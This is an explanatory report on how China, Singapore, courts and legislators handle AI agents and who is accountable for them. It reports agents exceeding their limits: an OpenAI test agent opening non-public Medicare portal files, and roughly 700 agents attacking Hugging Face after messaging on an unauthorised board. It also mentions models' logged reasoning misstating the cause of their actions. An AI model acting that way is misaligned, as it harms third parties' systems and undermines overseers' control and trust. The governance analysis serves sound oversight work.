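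## China and Singapore: government frameworks written for agents

The EU AI Act covers AI agents without defining them, but China and Singapore have each published a document specifically about agents. Both documents address which of an agent's decisions a person must make or approve. Neither grades agents on numbered autonomy levels or creates new legal duties for the companies that build or use them.

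### Three classes of decision in China

On 8 May 2026, three Chinese government bodies issued the *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents*: the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The document describes agents as "intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*.

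Most of this definition matches the observe-decide-act loop, but it adds memory. It is unclear whether an agent that keeps no memory between tasks would count, but this matters little as long as the Opinions attach no duties to the term.

The Opinions divide decisions into three classes: those only the user may make, those the agent may make if the user authorises it, and those the agent may make on its own. For a shopping agent, the first class might include taking out a loan, the second paying for an order, and the third comparing prices.

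These examples are guesses, because the Opinions call for clear boundaries between the classes but do not define them. Geopolitechs expects that features such as placing orders, deleting files and emailing customers, once ordinary product choices, will increasingly become regulatory questions.

Users also keep the right to know what an agent does on its own, and the final say over it. The final say is easy to preserve when an agent sorts search results, because the user can sort them again, but much harder when it makes a payment, which the user may discover only after the money has gone. Taken literally, the rule would restrict the third class to actions that the user can reverse or has time to cancel.

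### Identity, records and recalls

The Opinions propose exploring registration platforms that would give agents digital identities and list what each agent can do. People could look up an agent's developer, its compliance certificates and how it connects to other software. The proposed entries do not include the person or company an agent works for, so registration alone could not show who authorised a particular purchase.

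The three bodies want to explore using blockchain (a shared record that is difficult to alter) and similar technologies to make agents' behaviour traceable in "key application scenarios". They do not specify what a log should contain or how long anyone must keep it.

The Opinions apply their strictest measures to sensitive sectors and key industries. The cyberspace authorities and each sector's regulator would decide where companies may use agents, and would require filing (giving the authorities details of the agent), testing and product recalls. For lower-risk fields such as daily entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on companies' own assessments, reports to the authorities, and rules set by platforms and industry bodies.

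The Opinions do not list the sensitive sectors, but Geopolitechs expects the strictest treatment for agents in finance, medicine, government approvals, the courts and public security. The Opinions also do not specify what a recall would mean for software, such as whether it would cover purchases that a faulty agent had already made.

### Which provisions bind

Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the document as "implementation guidelines". The Opinions have no effective date and no penalties, and they mostly direct the work of officials:

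| Subject | What the Opinions provide | Effect on a company |
|---|---|---|
| Classes of decision | Officials should define the boundaries | None until a law, rule or mandatory standard defines them |
| Agent identity | Officials should explore registration platforms | None yet |
| Traceability | Officials should explore technical methods for key uses | None yet |
| Filing, testing and recall | Regulators should apply them in sensitive sectors, in line with laws and standards | Binding where another law or rule requires them |
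| Mandatory standards | Support for writing them in healthcare, transport, media and public security | Binding once they are in force |
| User agreements | Officials should guide platforms to set out each side's rights and responsibilities | Binding on the parties as a contract, if they accept one |

The Opinions do not contain the date 15 July 2026, although some accounts describe them as enforceable from then. Separate Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect that day. The two are easy to confuse because the Opinions also warn against agents that encourage emotional dependence.

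The Opinions may still influence companies because the bodies that issued them also regulate the industry. Binding rules may also follow. The State Council, China's central government, called for faster progress on AI legislation in its 2026 work plan, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

The government also wants people to use agents more. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official cited a target of more than 70% adoption of new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and named privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control as risks. Much of the document promotes agents in 19 areas, from farming to the courts.

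### A Chinese standard with levels

Also on 8 May 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other government bodies launched GB/Z 177-2026, a standard that does have numbered levels. It grades the intelligence of consumer devices, starting with phones, computers, televisions, smart glasses, car cockpits, speakers and earphones.

The four levels are L1 (response), L2 (tool), L3 (assistance) and L4 (collaboration), according to an article in China Electronics News (2026) by research institutes, including a testing centre under the ministry. Testers examine the device's perception, cognition, execution, memory and learning. They assess what it can do both by itself and with help from the cloud. The standard does not yet define L4, but the committee plans to add it in a later revision.

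These levels measure capability. For example, a car cockpit at GB/Z L3 must understand complex requests that combine speech with other input, plan tasks as circumstances change and learn from context, according to Gasgoo's *MIIT Releases National Standard for AI Terminal Intelligence Grading*. Two phones with these abilities could both be at GB/Z L3 even if one required the user's approval for every purchase and the other never did.

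The levels do not require oversight or record-keeping either. SESEC's *AI Terminal Intelligence Grading Standards Published for Consumer Products* (2026), from a European project that monitors Chinese standards, classifies the series as a technical guidance document. However, the ministry plans a product catalogue that incorporates the grades, and SESEC expects this to give them informal influence over the market. China Electronics News suggests that local governments could offer larger trade-in subsidies for higher-graded devices.

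Manufacturers therefore have a commercial reason to seek a high grade, and many already have one. Leikeji, a Chinese technology site, reports that 66 products from 17 companies reached L3 in the first test results, published on 17 July 2026. A buyer could easily mistake that grade for evidence that a device's agent is safe to run unsupervised.

### Singapore's limits before deployment

Singapore's guidance is more detailed. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body for the country's digital and media industries, launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but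 organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is what the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how freely the agent decides how to reach its goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much people are involved. IMDA adapts the Feng scale into four unnumbered degrees of human involvement, one of which combines Feng's collaborator and consultant roles.

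Before deploying an agent, an organisation should assess how much harm a mistake could do and how likely one is. The harm depends partly on the agent's access to sensitive data and on whether people can reverse its actions. Mistakes are more likely if the agent has more autonomy, a more complex task or more contact with outside systems.

IMDA then recommends that the organisation limit the agent by giving it only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where one exists, and having a way to take it offline. Wherever possible, the organisation should enforce these limits through software rather than a prompt.

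IMDA also wants each agent to have its own verifiable identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Its permissions should be time-limited, non-transferable and no broader than those of the person who granted them. IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems do not work well when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or when an agent creates further agents.

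One of IMDA's case studies describes how Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, enforces such limits on the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The hardware also handles the salaries and bank details, so the agent never sees them and a malicious prompt cannot extract them from the agent. This is the company's own account, and the case study gives no error rates.

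Organisations can also limit an agent by introducing it gradually. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital government services, first gave coding agents only to its own staff. It restricted the agents to low-risk systems and did not let them use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It is now extending access to other agencies and will later extend it to contractors.

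### Dividing the work and asking for approval

Several companies may contribute to one agent, including the model's developer, the suppliers of its tools and the company that assembles the product. IMDA's position is that the organisation that deploys the agent, and the people who oversee it, remain accountable for its actions. It suggests dividing the work like this:

| Party | Suggested responsibilities |
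|---|---|
| Outside developers and suppliers | Disclose what the agent can do and how it handles data; accept agreed terms on security and performance |
| Leaders of the deploying organisation | Decide permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation procedures |
| Product team | Design, test and monitor the agent; teach people to use it |
| Cybersecurity team | Set basic security rules; test the agent with simulated attacks |
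| Users | Follow the usage policy, attend training and report faults |

This table divides tasks and does not assign legal liability. The EU AI Act sets separate legal duties for providers and deployers of high-risk systems, while IMDA largely leaves companies to divide duties in their contracts. If a contract leaves gaps, the deploying organisation should reconsider whether it can accept the risk. A small company may have little power to change a large model developer's terms, so its only realistic option may be to give the agent less access.

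IMDA asks for human approval at four kinds of checkpoint: high-stakes decisions, such as those in healthcare or law; irreversible actions; unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal; and limits set by users, such as a maximum price for purchases.

IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that should have approval, but elsewhere it describes an agent that needs approval only for payments above a preset amount. An organisation could therefore conclude that every payment needs a person's approval, or that only large ones do.

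Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking permission to run them. For complex decisions, such as approving a plan, IMDA suggests letting people edit the proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

To check whether people are reading approval requests, IMDA recommends measuring how quickly they respond and how often they reject or change an action. A low rejection rate could mean that the approver is careless or that the agent rarely makes mistakes. Organisations would need to examine some of the approved actions to find out which.

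IMDA also says an agent should treat silence as a refusal when its supervisor is unreachable. Under that rule, a clerk who was asleep would not become responsible for a payment request sent at two in the morning.

### What Singapore wants in the log

IMDA recommends choosing what to log based on what the logs are for, such as stopping an agent in time, finding a fault or auditing. Database changes and financial transactions take priority. Logs should cover the user's exchanges with the agent, the agent's tool use and the model's reasoning. Nobody should be able to delete the records of failures.

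IMDA warns that a model's written explanation may not give the real cause of its actions, so logged reasoning needs careful handling. For example, a shopping agent might log that a shop was "chosen for the best reviews" when the agent actually picked it because it appeared at the top of the page. The record of which pages the agent opened is more reliable evidence.

Agents can produce far more log entries than people can read, so IMDA suggests automatic alerts, for example when an agent attempts unauthorised access or calls the same tool too many times. Serious alerts should stop the agent until a person has looked at the case, while minor ones can wait for a scheduled review.

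### One purchase under both frameworks

Suppose a user asks a shopping app to buy women's running shoes in size 8 for up to $120. The company behind the app built its agent on another company's model and set the agent to ask before any payment over $100. The agent compares 12 shops and chooses a pair for $110 that the user cannot return. It asks the user for approval, pays, and sends the shop the user's address.

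| Question | Chinese Opinions | Singapore framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the payment? | The user, although the original request may count as authorisation | The user, just before payment, because the price is above the company's limit |
| What does the company record? | No set contents; traceability is a goal for "key" uses, which may not include shopping | The payment, the agent's identity and use of tools, and the user it acted for; the approval should be recorded too, so that the company can audit it |
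| Who answers for a mistake? | Whoever is responsible under existing law and the user agreement | The app company, as deployer; its contract may let it recover money from the model developer |

Neither framework makes clear whether the agent could buy a $90 pair without asking. In China, the user's request might authorise the payment in advance, but the Opinions do not explain whether one authorisation can cover a whole task. In Singapore, the agent could pay without asking if the company follows IMDA's example of a preset amount, but not if the company treats every payment as irreversible.

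A purchase can be within the budget and still include something the user has not authorised. For example, the shop's website might lead the agent to add an $8 protection plan to the $110 shoes. The $118 total is within the budget, so a check on the amount alone would miss the addition. Under the Chinese rule, the plan would probably exceed the user's authorisation, because the user asked only for shoes. An approval request that lists each item would let the user notice the plan.

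The personal details given to an agent need a limit as well. Google and several Singapore agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In many cases it included personal details the application did not need, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required. A shopping agent could likewise give the shop a phone number or birthday along with the address. Withholding unnecessary details from the agent would be safer than telling it not to share them.

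Now suppose the agent buys men's size 8 by mistake, and the approval request described the item only as "running shoes, size 8, $110". The user approved the payment but had no chance to catch the error or learn that the shop refuses returns. An investigator would need the exact text the user saw to assess the company's responsibility fairly, because a log that contains only the word "approved" would make the mistake look like the user's.

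IMDA advises companies to give users a human contact for complaints, and the Opinions encourage clear user agreements. Neither document gives users a right to a refund, which would depend on the contract and other law.

Responsibility changes again if users run the agent themselves. When someone runs their own copy of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people control through chat apps, no separate company deploys it, so the user would be both deployer and end user. IMDA advises against using OpenClaw without extra safeguards in systems that handle financial transactions.

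### Classes of decision and classes of system

Classing the shopping agent's decisions separately shows where the user has to act, much like setting a CSA level for each kind of action.

Dayos, a software company based in Singapore, applied the idea to its own IT support agent, according to another of IMDA's case studies. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, though the person who made the request confirms the solution. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

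These groups resemble the three Chinese classes and have the same weakness, in that it can be hard to decide where a case belongs. Dayos puts "access requests" in the first group and "permission modifications" in the last, but an employee's request for access to payroll data could arguably belong in either. Since the agent reads each request and decides whether to handle it, a wrong classification could let it make a change reserved for people, unless separate software blocks it.

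Decisions that are harmless separately can also cause harm in combination. A shopping agent might be allowed to choose a shop, choose a product and fill in an order form alone. But by the time the user approves the payment, the agent has already decided which of 12 shops offers the best deal and eliminated the alternatives. The user decides only whether to buy the shoes on the screen.

The Chinese Opinions use two classifications, one for decisions and another for applications by sector and possible impact. The second is needed because some duties, such as testing and recall, have to apply to a whole system rather than to a type of decision such as payments. This second classification is closer to the EU's use-based approach. An agent that buys shoes and one that orders medicines for a hospital might both need authorisation to pay, but only the hospital's agent would be likely to need filing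 and official tests.

The two classifications also affect each other. If the app's user switches on automatic payment, one decision moves from the second Chinese class towards the third, and the whole agent becomes riskier. IMDA suggests that a change in autonomy may require a full governance review. A company could not carry out a review each time a customer changes the setting, so it would have to assess both settings beforehand, like the recruitment agent's provider.

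## Who answered: Air Canada, California and OpenAI

China's Opinions and Singapore's framework leave the consequences of harm done by an agent largely to contracts and existing law. That law has begun to give some answers about who is accountable, though accountability means something different in each of these cases. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for a wrong answer from its chatbot. California barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. OpenAI had to explain to an Australian parliamentary inquiry why one of its agents had opened non-public files on a government health portal.

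### Four meanings of "accountable"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), imagined a sea captain who got drunk and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers because looking after them was his job. He was responsible for the wreck because his drinking caused it, and responsible in law because a court found him negligent. The political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), uses "accountability" differently, to mean the duty to explain one's conduct to people who can ask questions and pass judgement.

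All four meanings apply to AI agents. Suppose the invoice agent crashes after making a payment, restarts, and pays the same supplier again:

| Meaning | Question | Answer for the double payment |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | What led to the loss? | The agent's second payment, and the software fault behind it |
| Holding the assigned role | Whose job was it to prevent the loss? | The accounts manager, if the company named the manager as the agent's overseer |
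| Owing an explanation | Who has to account for it, and to whom? | The manager to the finance director, and the company to its auditors |
| Being legally liable | Who has to pay compensation or face a penalty? | Usually the company, if an outsider suffers a loss |

Responsibility for a loss can be split among several parties. The AI agent that caused it can't be fired or pay compensation, and the manager may have to explain a fault that only the software's developer could have prevented.

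The law also distinguishes between natural persons, who are human beings, and legal persons, such as companies. A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. An AI agent is neither a natural nor a legal person. When a court orders a company to pay, the money comes from the company and not normally from its managers or shareholders.

A company can be liable without having put any individual in charge of an agent. Some official advice is meant to prevent this. *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, guidance on the Australian government's cyber security website, tells large organisations to make a named executive accountable for the risks from their own and attackers' use of AI. The executive then has an assigned role and a duty to explain, but the appointment alone does not make them liable to an outsider who suffers a loss.

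### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the website's chatbot said that customers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare after travelling if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page that said the fare could not be claimed after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the reduction on 17 November.

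Air Canada refused. In February 2023 one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt then took the case to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". That often-quoted phrase is his wording, not Air Canada's. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and it was responsible for everything on the site.

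The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been more like an employee, because a company is generally legally responsible for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work.

Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts. Rivers found all of them:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, because it was selling a service to a consumer.
2. The chatbot's statement was misleading.
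3. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. Customers do not have to check one part of a website against another.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result, because they would not have flown at short notice for the full fare.

The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, intended as the difference between the full and reduced fares, including taxes and charges. With interest and $125 in fees, Air Canada had to pay $812.02. The individual amounts in the decision give a difference of $670.88, but the tribunal made two $10 errors in its sums, both in the airline's favour.

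The ruling has limited authority because, as Business Law Today points out, it is not a court decision. Air Canada also gave no information about how the chatbot worked and did not provide the contract terms it relied on, so another company with a well-drafted contract might do better. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on automated tools that follow pre-programmed rules. The decision does not establish that the chatbot ran on a language model.

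The chatbot only gave information and could not sell a ticket or pay a refund, so it would be at CSA L0. Liability therefore arose at the lowest level of the scale. At this level, people usually picture an employee considering the AI's advice before acting on it. Here, the advice went straight to a customer, who acted on it, knew less about the fare rules than Air Canada did and had no duty to check them. If companies were liable only for agents that take actions, Moffatt would have had no claim.

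### California's ban on one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars defendants from making an argument like the one Rivers attributed to Air Canada. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. Baker Botts also says some AI developers had tried to argue that the AI system, not the company, caused the harm.

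The law adds a single section, 1714.46, to the state's Civil Code. It applies when someone claims that AI harmed them and sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it. The defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". The section covers any AI system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so it sets no minimum level of autonomy and applies to both a chatbot that answers questions and an agent that pays suppliers overnight.

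The section does not by itself make anyone liable. Under existing law, people are responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, according to a California Legislature floor analysis (2025). A claimant still has to prove that lack of care or some other ground for liability. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences remain.

If the supplier whose confidential prices the invoice agent emailed to a competitor sued the company using the agent, the company could not tell the court that the agent made the decision alone. It could still make at least three other arguments:

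- **Causation:** the supplier would have lost the contract anyway, because the competitor already had a better product.
- **Foreseeability:** a careful company would have had no reason to expect the mistake.
- **Comparative fault:** the agent's developer was partly or mainly to blame, so the developer should bear that share of the loss.

The law bars a company from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but may allow it to argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. These arguments are similar, and a court could distinguish them by asking what the company knew and did, rather than how independent the agent was. A company whose logs show three earlier emails with the wrong attachment will struggle to call the fourth unforeseeable. The defence is stronger if a company tested the agent on thousands of realistic emails without finding a fault.

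California judges will have to decide where that line falls. The section has been in force only since January 2026, and civil cases often take years to reach a ruling that other courts can follow. The section also applies only to civil claims, so it does not determine when an agent's conduct can make a company guilty of a crime, a question that came up in Australia.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

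In June 2026, while testing an unreleased model, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, operates the portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records.

In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct the order of events. With the later hearing and the government's response added, the timeline is:

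| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness, informs the country's digital intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
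| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister's account becomes public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts the recommendations of its review | 144 |

Other accounts differ by a day. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the discovery on 11 August and counts 84 days until the notice, because it starts from 18 June, the US date when the agent opened the files.

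OpenAI found the incident in a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs, after the evidence had been in its own data for almost eight weeks. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company later said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on using AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents of this kind. Complete logs can therefore make an action traceable in principle without anyone noticing that something is wrong.

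Services Australia had not noticed the access. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the hearing that the breach might never have come to light without his company's email. The agency then checked its own logs to see whether the agent had done only what OpenAI described. Without those logs, OpenAI would have been the only source of evidence about its agent's conduct.

The next delay resulted from a human decision. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI took about four weeks to tell Australia after documenting the incident, and that it attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon explained that staff had seen the matter as technical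 and wanted to reach technical counterparts. He accepted that the company should have contacted ministers, and said that it would now report incidents before it fully understood them. It had told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours.

The government was slow too. Nobody noticed OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the incident until nine days after the email was sent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also look at why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

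### Who answered for it

Kwon opened his evidence with an apology. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). As the company's representative, Kwon had to give the inquiry an explanation, but that does not mean he was responsible for the test. KBC's account of the hearing does not identify anyone who approved the test or was assigned to monitor it.

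The explanation was partly voluntary. LBC's *Australia to create regulator after OpenAI agents broke into a government website* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the inquiry that they can currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to.

Nobody has faced legal consequences. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. But the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Head Topics also writes that the agent broke no current law, but doesn't name anyone who reached that conclusion. Without an investigation or trial, that claim is best treated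 as untested.

Criminal law is harder to apply to agents than the law on compensation. Serious offences usually require a guilty state of mind, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. A person who breaks into a computer generally intends to, but OpenAI described its agent's actions as unintended. A court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person, so a prosecutor would have to show that the company or one of its employees had the guilty state of mind.

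To get around this problem, the government's review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The offence would apply to a company that develops an AI model that causes harm and "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Prosecutors would not need to show that anyone intended the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia has had a "failure to prevent" offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

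The proposed offence would punish the company, as a legal person. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom Bot Mutiny also quotes, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that fines hardly affect them. A penalty for individuals would be harder to ignore, but prosecutors would have to show which executive was responsible, which could be difficult because a large company can divide decisions among many people.

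CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that Australia "will make it mandatory" for AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue, but the review's recommendation asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting within set time limits. No such duty exists yet. Albanese plans to include one in legislation in 2027, along with a new regulator that he says could impose "significant penalties" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The review also suggested legal protection for companies that report promptly. Without some protection, developers have a reason not to search their old logs for incidents.

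### Nine days for Hugging Face

OpenAI linked its agents to another break-in much more quickly. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, suffered an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. According to its own *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack.

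| Interval | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| From the act until OpenAI connected it to its agents | About 54 days | 7 to 9 days |
| Who noticed first | OpenAI, in old records | Hugging Face |
| From the act until the public knew of a breach | 97 days | 3 to 5 days |

The main difference was that Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public, which gave OpenAI a particular event to look for in its records. In the Medicare case, nobody outside OpenAI had raised an alarm, and the agent's run was one among billions. OpenAI found the Medicare incident during the review that followed the Hugging Face attack, so the incident might have gone undiscovered for longer if Hugging Face had missed the attack.

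The two incidents suggest that the time until someone answers for an agent's act depends heavily on whether the victim can detect it, so a company that other people's agents visit needs its own records. Two incidents are too few to establish a typical delay, however, and an attack by hundreds of agents is easier to notice than one agent opening files.

It took nine days to name OpenAI as the source of the attack and more than six weeks to publish an independent account of what the individual agents had done. METR published that account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on 26 August. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

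### Why the person is hard to name

A company is usually easier to identify than the person whose decision led to the harm, partly because many people contribute to an agent. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of "many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). In the case of the confidential prices, the customer and its suppliers might each have done a reasonable job, and the mistake might have arisen only from the combination of their work. AB 316 helps by denying everyone in the chain the same excuse, but a court still has to divide the blame.

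Logs can help narrow down who is at fault. If they show that the model chose the right attachment but the email connection sent a different one, the model's developer is probably not at fault. Logs help less when a company that may be at fault holds the only copy. A customer can reduce that risk by requiring access to the relevant logs in its contract with each supplier.

The chain gets longer when an agent's "user" is itself an AI, as the Feng scale allows. Suppose a manager asks a purchasing agent to restock the office kitchen. The purchasing agent asks a second agent to find suppliers, and the second agent signs the company up for a two-year coffee contract. The manager never asked for a contract. To reconstruct what happened, the company needs the manager's original request, each instruction between the agents, and the limits that applied to each one.

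The chain can also cross between organisations. If the coffee supplier's agent drew up the contract, each company holds half the conversation. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) describes a Gradient Institute study of the risks when agents from different organisations interact. Australia's AI Safety Institute chose the study as its first publication.

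In the Hugging Face attack, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages on a board that nobody had authorised. An investigator can find out who started the evaluation, who designed the barriers and who was meant to watch. Those people may have done their jobs badly, but none of them ordered the attack, and no chain of instructions led back to anyone who wanted it.

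Sometimes the named overseer has no real control, like the safety driver in a moral crumple zone. A company might appoint a "head of agent oversight" who receives a monthly report but has no power to switch anything off, so they could explain a harmful action afterwards but not stop it.

Since the June incident, OpenAI has introduced real-time monitoring of models in training, with an alarm when one uses the internet in a way it should not. Staff can then stop the training, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Without an alarm, an employee supervising such a test would have had little chance of catching one agent among so many.

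Responsibility is even harder to assign when outsiders test a model. A developer may give an independent organisation early access, sometimes with fewer safeguards, so that it can look for dangerous abilities. If the model breaks into somebody's computer during the test, both may be involved, because the developer supplied the model but the tester may have set the task and built the barriers around it. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that misconfigured evaluations had led to the breaches. Responsibility for a misconfigured test depends partly on who configured it, so a contract for outside testing should state who builds the barriers, who watches the test and who warns any victims.

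The Australian parliamentary committee wants independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report their safety findings, according to Xinhua. These experts would owe the public an explanation of what they saw. It would be unfair to blame them for a test's results unless they could stop the test.

### The responsibility gap

All of these difficulties assume that someone is responsible and that the problem is to find them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that in some cases nobody is. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he considered machines that learn while in use, and his argument goes roughly as follows:

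1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, this condition points to someone. If the operator follows the manual and the machine fails, the manufacturer is responsible. If the operator ignores the manual, the operator is.
3. A learning machine changes the rules it follows after it leaves the factory. The manufacturer cannot predict its later behaviour, and neither can the operator.
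4. Nobody therefore has enough control to be responsible for some of its actions, and the machine is not responsible either.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill. The recruitment agent whose memory gradually biased it against people with career breaks closely resembles the machines he meant.

But people can be responsible for using a machine they can't predict. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is to blame for doing so, even without knowing which child it will bite. Similarly, the company could be held responsible for giving the recruitment agent a memory and never testing the results. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether complicated technology creates a responsibility gap depends on how people choose to design it and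 share out responsibility for it.

This objection applies better to careless companies than to careful ones. Suppose the company tested the agent every month with well-chosen CVs and a recruiter checked samples of its decisions, but the agent still treated one candidate unfairly in a way nobody had reason to expect. It seems wrong to blame the recruiter. Such cases also occur outside AI, as when a doctor prescribes the right drug to a patient who has an unknown allergy to it. Nobody is morally to blame, but the law can still provide compensation through insurance or strict liability.

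Compensating the rejected candidate, however, would not explain why the agent rejected her or make anyone responsible for preventing it from happening again. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes gaps in blame, in individuals' ability to explain what happened, in public officials' duty to explain, and in people's willingness to prevent harm.

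Daniel Tigard is more sceptical. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), he argues that besides blaming whoever had direct control, people can hold one another responsible in many ways, such as demanding explanations, expressing disapproval or asking for changes. The Medicare hearing offers some support for his view. Kwon apologised, explained the delay and described new safeguards, although nobody at OpenAI had intended the agent to open the files. Those who wanted a penalty would still consider this response incomplete.

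John Danaher, by contrast, accepts that some responsibility gaps may be welcome. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he points out that some decisions harm someone whatever one chooses, such as which of two patients gets the last hospital bed. Handing the choice to a machine could spare a person the blame. That may be humane for an exhausted doctor, but it would also suit a hospital that wanted to avoid questions about why it had so few beds.

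Matthias's condition also depends on when the harm occurs. Experience changes what people can foresee, so a repeated incident can be negligent even if nobody was to blame the first time. In June 2026 OpenAI could argue with some plausibility that it had not expected a research task to end in a government computer. After the Hugging Face attack in July, that argument would be much harder to make about a similar test.

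### Legal personality for AI

If no human is to blame, one possible solution is to make the AI a legal person so that it can be held liable itself. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as "electronic persons" that would have to make good any damage they caused.

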